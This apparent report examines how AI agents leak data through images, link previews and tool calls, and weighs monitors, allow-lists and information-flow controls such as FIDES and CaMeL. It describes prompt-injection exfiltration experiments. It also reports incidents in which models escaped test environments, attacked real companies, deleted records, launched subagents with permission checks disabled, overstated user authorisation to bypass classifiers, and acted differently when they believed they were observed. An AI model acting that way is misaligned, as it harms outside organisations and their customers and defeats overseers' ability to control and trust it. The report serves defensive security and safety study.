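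A monitor that reads only the final answer sees an image's address but not whether any software requested the image. It also misses pages that the agent opened before answering, as in ShadowLeak. A monitor that reads the agent's full transcript catches more, because it also sees the tool calls, which the model writes as text.

A tool-call monitor sees an address before the tool requests it, so it can stop the request. But displaying an answer isn't a tool call, so this monitor misses requests for images in chat windows and diagrams. Lee and colleagues compare the diagram leak they found to the abuse of a web-fetch tool. Both have the same effect, but only the web-fetch call appears in the tool log.

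A network monitor records traffic leaving machines on its own network, whatever caused it, but not traffic from machines elsewhere. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the monitor can usually record which server a machine contacted but not the path or query, where the private text would be. A company can decrypt and inspect its employees' traffic, but not traffic from a messaging company's servers.

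| Automatic fetch | Who makes the outside request | Who can log it, apart from the receiving server | Where a monitor would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a chat answer | The user's browser | The user's network | Tool calls |
| Image sent through a relay | The relay | The relay's operator | Tool calls; the user's network shows only the relay |
| Link preview made on a server | The messaging company | The messaging company | The agent's network |
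| Page that an agent opens | The machine that runs the agent's tools | The agent's operator | The final answer |
| Diagram or HTML preview | The user's device | The user's network | Tool calls; also the text, if a script assembles the address |
| Answer shown later in an email or log | The reader's device or mail provider | The reader's network or mail provider | Any monitor that stops when the conversation ends |
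| DNS lookup by an agent's code | DNS servers acting for the code container | The container's operator | The final answer; filters that check only web traffic |

No single organisation holds all these logs, and most of them don't show which conversation caused a request. The application that displays the answer could fill this gap by recording each address before loading it, along with the conversation the address came from.

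### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often a leak would escape someone who reads only the final answer. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and ran it entirely on their own machines. When a user mentioned a web address, the agent's software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context. (Unlike the link previews that leak data themselves, this one only brought in hostile instructions. The agent then sent the data with a separate web request.)

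In every run, the user asked for a summary of the page and the context contained an invented secret. The researchers varied where on the page the instructions appeared, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the data left in one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 attack runs, and did another 120 control runs with harmless pages.

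The agent contacted the researchers' collecting server in 423 of the attack runs (88%) and in none of the control runs. In 95% of those 423 runs, the final answer looked harmless, so someone reading it would have had no reason to suspect a leak.

When the agent went directly to the page and used a single request, the attack worked in 97% to 100% of runs, wherever the instructions were placed. Cleaning only the page's visible text would therefore not have stopped attacks through the title or description.

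The 95% figure is good evidence against relying on the final answer, although the paper's list of metrics doesn't include a rule for judging an answer harmless. It is much weaker evidence about tool-call monitoring. Every leak in the experiment went through the agent's web-request tool, so a complete log of tool calls would have contained all 423. If the data had left through an image in the answer, the answer would have contained the image's address and the tool log would have been empty.

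The control runs show that the hostile instructions caused the requests. They don't measure how many false alarms a network monitor would raise in practice, because a harmless page gave the agent no reason to contact that particular server, while a working research agent contacts unfamiliar servers all day.

### Testing the defences

Lan and colleagues then took one of the combinations in which the attack had always worked and added defences to it.

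| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
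| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

Each row is based on only 30 runs. The hardened system prompt failed in 20 of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 49% to 81%. With the tags added, it failed in 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 20 leaks and none is too large to be chance, so the main finding that blocking the request worked much better than asking the model to ignore hostile text holds for this setup.

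The allow-list's perfect score was almost guaranteed, however, because the researchers chose a server that was clearly not on the list. They didn't test an approved domain that forwards requests, like the Teams domain in EchoLeak, though they acknowledge that open redirects and compromised sites make allow-lists harder to use in practice. They call the allow-list a network defence, but it ran inside the agent's tool, so it wouldn't have applied to an image that the user's browser loaded.

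The results for the other filters are weaker. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any path containing the word "collect", which was in the address of the study's own collecting server, but a real attacker could use a different word.

The share of runs with an attempt also fell, from 100% to 23% with the word filter and to zero with the filter for random-looking text, and it isn't clear why. The filters checked requests that the model had already written, and the paper doesn't describe telling the model about the filters. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret when the word filter was on and avoided random-looking text when the other filter was on. But a rewritten secret that got past the word filter should have reached the server, and none did. Perhaps the filters' descriptions reached the model, or the software counted attempts differently in these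 tests. Until someone repeats the tests, the lack of leaks with either filter is weak evidence of how well the filters work.

The paper also reports two figures that conflict with its definition of Leak@k. Leak@k is the share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in at least one of the first k requests, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. For runs that spread the data over several requests, the paper reports 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3. At least one of these must be wrong, or the researchers calculated them by a different rule. The paper's claim that spreading the data reduced leakage in single requests by 73% depends on the Leak@1 figure. The paper also defines a measure of how often the whole secret arrived, but gives no result for it.

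The researchers acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the model's context, the system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls, and nothing cleaned the page's text. But the hostile instructions were simple, so the researchers consider their success rates a lower bound. Because the setup and the simple instructions push the result in opposite directions, 88% isn't an estimate of how often deployed products would leak.

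Lan and colleagues also argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Later results don't support a simple trend. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no added defence. GPT-4.1 failed in 36% of the attacks, while the newer Claude Fable 5 failed in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. The least capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed in only 2%. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model tested with them.

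### Looking for dangerous links partway through

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, looked for dangerous links at several points in an agent's work, not only at the end. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises the results, refines the summary and formats a final report, always in that order.

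They inserted hostile text directly into the search results and then checked the output of the three later stages. This showed which stage let the text through, and it meant they didn't have to get a hostile document to rank highly in a search. The results therefore don't measure how often a search would return hostile text.

In one scenario, the text told the agent to add an image and a link to its report and to fill in the user's details in both URLs. A second model scored the output 1 if the agent had filled in the details, 0.5 if the links appeared without them, and 0 if the attack had failed. In a published example, the agent put the links in a separate section of the report and included the details of an invented user.

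The full test ran 21 attacks five times in each of 22 scenarios, for a total of 2,310 runs. The scenarios included biased advice and false figures as well as links. For hostile text in search results, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The later stages evidently removed some of the material, though nobody had designed them as a defence. A monitor that reads only the final report would therefore underestimate how often hostile text influences this agent. The intermediate summaries could also leak data if a developer opened them in a log viewer that loads images.

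The researchers then told the last stage not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. This roughly halved the scores in the scenarios that involved such material, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. They didn't measure whether the instruction made ordinary reports worse.

The scoring model was reasonably reliable. It gave the same score as a person for 77% of 99 sampled reports and was within half a point for 98%. Its average score was slightly lower than the human average, so the true risk may be a little higher.

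A high score means only that a dangerous address appeared in the text. Developers would still have to test whether their own viewer loads it.

### Tracking where data came from

Lan and colleagues recommend marking web content as "tainted" when it enters the system and carrying the mark over to any tool call the content influences, even if the data in the request looks harmless. This is a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed decades ago to keep secret and public data apart.

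FIDES, from Microsoft, applies it to agents. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain, FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the stricter combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, a summary of both gets this list:

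{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

A summary of two documents is labeled untrusted if either document is. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. The policy can require that no untrusted data influenced the decision to take a consequential action, such as a payment, and that every recipient of a message is allowed to read its contents. An attacker can't use persuasive text to bypass these rules, because the software checks labels and doesn't interpret the text.

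A simple version of this would be very restrictive, since one email from a stranger would make everything the agent did afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text into a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If necessary, a separate model with no tools can read it. The developer can limit that model's reply to yes or no, which carries at most one bit, and can decide to accept that much influence.

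CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the two roles more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program before any outside data arrives. A second model, which has no tools, processes the outside data. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and can check it against a policy before every tool call. Hostile text may still affect which of the planned steps the agent takes, but it can't add a step. Both systems build on Willison's earlier proposal to split work between a privileged model and a quarantined one.

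### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after checking by hand, for example because the policy had blocked the action the agent attempted. Without the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded, so keeping text in variables wasn't enough by itself.

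FIDES reduces task completion much more for some types of task than for others. With OpenAI's o1 model, the share of office tasks completed fell from 70% for the ordinary agent to 65% for FIDES, but the share of banking tasks fell from 96% to 56%. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. A better model can't fully solve this, because somebody still has to vouch for the file or approve the payment.

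*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo and that its use of two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on a multi-agent version of the benchmark, where it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the other three models already resisted nearly all the attacks. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

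The remaining attacks all exploited the boundary between agents. One agent correctly treated a web page as untrusted data, but then included some of it in its instructions to another agent, which trusted whatever the first one sent. An extended version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data separately stopped every attack in the benchmark, but lowered completion of the professional tasks by about three more points. The researchers turned off CaMeL's optional policies on where data may go, so these tests show whether hostile text could change an agent's actions, not whether CaMeL would keep private data from the wrong recipient.

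These drawbacks look smaller when the alternative is to ask a person to approve every risky action, which many products already do, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the agent knows the policies and plans around them. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also, for example, ask the user to vouch for an email once instead of approving ten separate actions based on it. Fewer requests should reduce the approval fatigue that weakens many defences in this area, but the study assumed that users would agree to each request and didn't test how carefully people decide.

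### Whether displayed text counts as an exit

If an agent with FIDES tried to open a web page with the Heron project's name in the address, a suitable policy would block the tool call. If the agent put the same address in an image in its answer, there would be no tool call to check. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES can limit its policy checks to tool calls. They add that if this assumption doesn't hold, a developer can check every action, including the final reply.

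The assumption is reasonable if displaying a reply only shows it to the user, who is allowed to read it. But an application that loads images also sends part of the reply to every server named in it. The researchers recognised this risk for messages, since their test policy blocked the agent from sending any that contained an untrusted link, but they didn't apply the same rule to answers. The quarantined model doesn't remove the problem either, because a model without tools can still write an image address.

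Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) advises that developers can skip FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools, because "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". But if an agent reads private email and displays its answers in a window that loads images, a wrong answer can leak data. Microsoft's documentation recommends cleaning the model's output, but as a general precaution separate from FIDES. FIDES also labels a tool's results "public" unless the developer specifies otherwise, so its limits on confidential data don't cover a private source that the developer forgot to label.

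According to Tallam and Miller's company response, CaMeL has a similar gap because it doesn't inspect the agent's final output. They mainly worry that a summary could repeat a hostile instruction to a person who then follows it. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious addresses and instructions, which would also catch some dangerous images, but they report no test of the scan. A rule based on labels would be harder to fool, since CaMeL already tracks where each value came from.

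Researchers have begun to treat an AI's answer as a channel through which data can leak. *GIF* (2026) lists generated outputs and summaries alongside tool calls and memory updates as routes for confidential information, and proposes measuring how much of an input can be recovered from an output. One test in *APPA* (2026) uses a hostile vendor post to try to extract a full record through the text of the final answer as well as by email. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) sends classified text only to the user's terminal and gives the agent a redacted version. This is safe as long as the terminal shows plain characters and isn't replaced with a window that loads images.

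A developer who already uses labels could extend them to the display with little extra machinery. Before loading an image, the application would check the label on the image's address and refuse if the address depends on data that the server's owner may not read. Unlike an allow-list, this check would still work if an approved server forwarded requests, provided the policy treated that server as public. But an image address that the model wrote after reading a private email would inherit the email's label even if it contained nothing from the email, so the application would block many harmless images. For most chat products, loading no outside images is simpler and gives much the same protection.

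The policy also has to apply when no outsider is involved. For sending email, the FIDES tests used a rule that lets an agent send private data to anyone as long as no untrusted content influenced the decision. This suits a user who wants to share a file, but it does not protect against a model that leaks data without outside instructions.

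## Agents that might leak data on purpose

An assistant could put the Heron project's name in an image address even if nobody had hidden an instruction in the user's email. A filter that looked for hostile text would then find none.

A model could leak data on purpose because someone trained it to and then distributed it. A model could also acquire an aim during ordinary training that its developers never intended, and leak data to pursue it. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

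### What a deliberate leak requires

Someone has to be able to read the data when it arrives. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can name a server they already run, but a model acting alone has no server. It would have to find a willing recipient or set up an account where it could collect the data later, and a monitor might notice these extra steps. But current agents can complete some of them. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, Claude Mythos 5 obtained an email address and registered an account on a public software repository without a person's help.

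The recipient also has to understand what arrives. That's easy when the private text is readable in the address. But if an agent leaks data only through its choice of public pages, the site owner has to know what each page stands for. The accomplices in the prisoners' problem share such a code, and so would a model and the person who had trained it to leak. A model that had developed its own aim probably wouldn't have a partner who knew its code, so it would more likely leak in plain text, which is easier to spot.

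The model may also detect that it is being watched. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Good behaviour in a test may therefore show only how a model acts when it expects to be observed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

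### Defences sorted by what they assume about the model

Many defences against prompt injection assume that the model behaves well unless someone interferes. The table shows which ones still work without that assumption.

| Defence | What it relies on | Does it stop a leak the model starts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for injected instructions | Hostile text in the incoming content | No |
| Training to ignore hidden commands | A model that wants to serve its user | No |
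| System prompt that forbids leaks | A model that obeys the prompt | Only if the model cooperates |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Reasoning that reflects what the model is doing | Sometimes |
| User approval | Accurate information and an attentive user | Sometimes |
| Fetch rule, such as the public-URL check | Software that checks every address | Mostly; the choice of page can still reveal a little |
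| Safe display | A viewer that loads nothing from outside | Yes, in that viewer |
| Egress control | Traffic that passes through the controlled network | Yes, for the machines and destinations it covers |

Some systems, such as FIDES, label data and check whether the recipient is allowed to read it. If the labels are correct, this check still works when the model itself starts the leak. Developers who are worried about the model should therefore run the check every time, even when no outsider could have influenced the agent.

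A fetch rule or firewall works regardless of the model's intent only if the agent can't change it. A coding agent that can edit its own allow-list could approve a new destination, and an agent that can start other agents might give them fewer restrictions than it has. In internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore counts controls that operate independently of the agent among the most reliable.

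Instructions to the model are still worth writing carefully, because they take little effort and most models usually follow them. After its incidents, Anthropic advised the organisations that test its models to tell a model that it should not use the internet, not that it has no internet access. The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open by mistake. A claim that the model has no access would then be false, and the model may become less likely to treat the rest of its situation as real.

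### Why user approval falls in between

Requiring user approval can stop a deliberate leak if software outside the model's control shows the user accurate information about the request. If the application copies the destination and data directly from the request, the model can't misdescribe them, as it could if it wrote the explanation itself. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised.

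Even with accurate information, the user has to judge whether the request makes sense. An injected instruction often produces something out of place, such as a logo from an unknown server in an email summary. A request the model makes on its own may fit the task much better, because the model can tailor it to what the user asked for and expects to see.

Developers also require approval only for the actions they thought to include. Copilot Cowork asked for approval before emailing other people but not before messaging its own user, and most chat windows load images without asking. An agent that knows which actions need approval could choose ones that don't. Prudentia plans this way to spare its users unnecessary questions, but the same skill would help a model trying to avoid a refusal.

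Asking users fewer questions can make them take each one more seriously. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row. Anthropic tested this classifier on records of three of its 2026 incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in one and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise. At 7%, three blocks in a row would be unusual, so the user might never have been asked.

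### Evidence from trained models and simulations

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models to leak stored user data when a trigger appeared in a conversation. This shows that such models can be built, but not how many models in use, if any, behave this way.

Matsuoka warns that if researchers tamper with a copy of a model and it then leaks data, this is no evidence that the original developer tampered with the release. He grades controlled demonstrations, observations of real products, confirmed incidents and untested hypotheses separately. He treats a scenario assembled from several laboratory results as hypothetical until somebody observes the whole scenario.

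As of 5 August 2026, he had found no public case of his full scenario, in which a later message activates a dormant behaviour in many agents, with destructive results. This is weak evidence about simple leaks, which could happen with just one agent, one confidential file and one open connection.

Tests of unmodified models are more relevant to whether a model might have an aim that nobody intended. Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment found that frontier models took harmful actions in simulated scenarios, including some involving blackmail and one involving corporate espionage. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. Such scenarios show that a model can act against the people it works for under some conditions, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers choose the conditions.

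### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It found a fourth in August, in records the first search had missed.

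All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in security exercises where the model had to find a piece of secret text on a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found when it studied the run |
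|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It knew the company was real; it attacked much less often in reruns that hinted the attack was unauthorised |
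| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | It stopped when it realised the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in the same depth |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the model moved private data out of a real company to somewhere it should not have been. This affected the company's customers, whatever the model's reason. But the model was trying to finish its exercise, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond the task or was trying to hide evidence or evade oversight.

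Anthropic instead identified two faults, which it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. A reckless model keeps trying to finish its task even when doing so could cause harm. A model with biased reasoning interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, as Mythos 5 did when it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

A later report covers behaviour that Anthropic considers much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four categories:

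- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool.

The URL-shortening cases come closest to an unprompted misuse of an automatic fetch. A URL shortener creates a short address that redirects to another, and a tool may check only the first. Anthropic's own summary mentions only a way around the tool's limits. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, describes this as smuggling information past restrictions, which could suggest a leak. The report also compares the cases to OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while looking for information.

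### Telling recklessness from an intent to leak

A reckless agent and a disloyal one may send the same request. If the reckless agent leaks data because this helps with its task, it will probably stop when leaking no longer helps. The disloyal agent wants the data to reach someone, so it will probably keep trying and may hide the attempt.

Developers could test whether an agent leaked data on purpose by adapting a method from Anthropic, whose researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed some of the evidence it saw. Opus 4.7 responded to hints about authorisation, which fits a model that had misunderstood its limits. A developer investigating a leak could change the task so that sending the data no longer helped complete it. If the agent still sent the data, recklessness would be a poor explanation. If it didn't, the result would be less informative, because a model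 that recognised the test might behave well until it was over.

The model's own explanation is weaker evidence than its behaviour in reruns. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the model had said. Anthropic's finding that the models had no separate goals also relies partly on their written reasoning, though the researchers used reruns and examined activity inside the models too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

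Automated monitors can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. With the internal research model, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms.

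Training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody deliberately planted. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat at its tasks, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. The attack involved stealing a token and reading a private dataset, even though the model was still pursuing its task. Preventing reckless behaviour is therefore worthwhile even for a company that sees no risk of disloyal models.

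### How often agents move data without permission

Anthropic's monitoring of actual use gives some idea of the rates. The workarounds and disabled permission checks by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. They were aimed at finishing the user's task. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* lists unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions.

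These rates are low, but a service that produced 100 million completions could still have up to 200 unauthorised transfers. The figure doesn't separate mistakes from deliberate leaks. It also includes only the transfers the monitor recognised, and a monitor is most likely to miss those disguised as normal work.

None of the incidents Anthropic describes involved an agent leaking data through an image, link preview or diagram without outside instructions. The public evidence of unprompted behaviour concerns agents that attacked systems or worked around restrictions. Rendering channels may be of little use for finishing a task, because the agent gets nothing back when an image loads in somebody else's browser.

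The reviews behind these reports would not reliably have found such a leak, either. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incident as severe as the first four, but that doesn't rule out less severe ones. Transcripts also don't show which images a browser requested.

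### Ordinary security or an untrusted insider

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks familiar methods are enough to handle this risk. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he treats OpenAI's incident as mainly a failure of containment and argues that the basics of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Anthropic's account partly supports him, since the company believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Matsuoka similarly points out that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send data out, even if somebody has trained it to try.

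Others would treat a capable model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has legitimate access and may misuse it. OpenAI's incident is the best evidence for this view, because the environment was sealed and the models found a flaw its operators didn't know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now lists the company's own models hacking out of its systems among the risks the company must contend with. An agent can also work for much longer than most employees would (Anthropic's test runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work), and a company can run thousands of copies with the same weaknesses.

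Before these incidents, developers had begun to consider that the model itself might be responsible for harm. Anthropic (2025) assessed whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions, leaving aside cases in which a person's harmful intentions were central. It concluded that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of this kind, but that conclusion doesn't cover the more capable models that came later.

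For automatic fetches, the two views lead to much the same controls, such as a viewer that loads no outside images. Under the insider view, developers should also expect an agent to look for any gap they have left. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape the environment, under close supervision and without internet access, before they begin an evaluation. This will find more gaps than reviewing the settings alone.

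The two views differ more over an agent that has behaved well so far. An ordinary security team might let it use both confidential files and the web because nothing has gone wrong. The 2026 incidents are a reason for more caution, since Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. But assuming that every assistant might leak data on purpose would be excessive for someone who wants help with a shopping list. Precautions should depend on what the agent can read and how much harm a leak would do.

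### Outbound limits around model weights

A model's weights are among the most valuable data an AI company has, and anyone who got a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model can't normally read its own weights, which are stored in files on the company's servers, so an agent would need access to those files before it could leak them. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

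Anthropic's computing clusters also block all outbound traffic by default, so a new service can't contact the internet until somebody allows it. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate, which should make it harder for an agent to use another service's connection.

Some connections have to stay open, including the one that delivers the model's answers to customers. The company's August post doesn't give a figure for how much data approved connections may carry. A cap would protect model weights particularly well because they are so large.

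Anthropic asks partners to block internet access by default during evaluations. The test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service must stay outside the environment. Partners should verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with them to determine whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its assigned scope.

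These measures took a lot of work. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. After the July incidents, it paused some evaluations, and it stopped higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks. In October, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. Without live access, evaluators learn less about how a model uses the web.

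A strict outbound block is easier to accept on a cluster that stores weights than in an assistant used for research, because the cluster's software rarely needs to browse. A company can recover some of the lost function by dividing the work between two agents. One searches the web and has no access to private files, while the other reads the files and has no outside connection. The user writes the search request, and the web agent sends its results to the private agent, which sends nothing back. This takes the user more time and prevents the private agent from looking up something it finds in a file. The arrangement protects the files only if the window that shows the private agent's answers loads nothing from outside.
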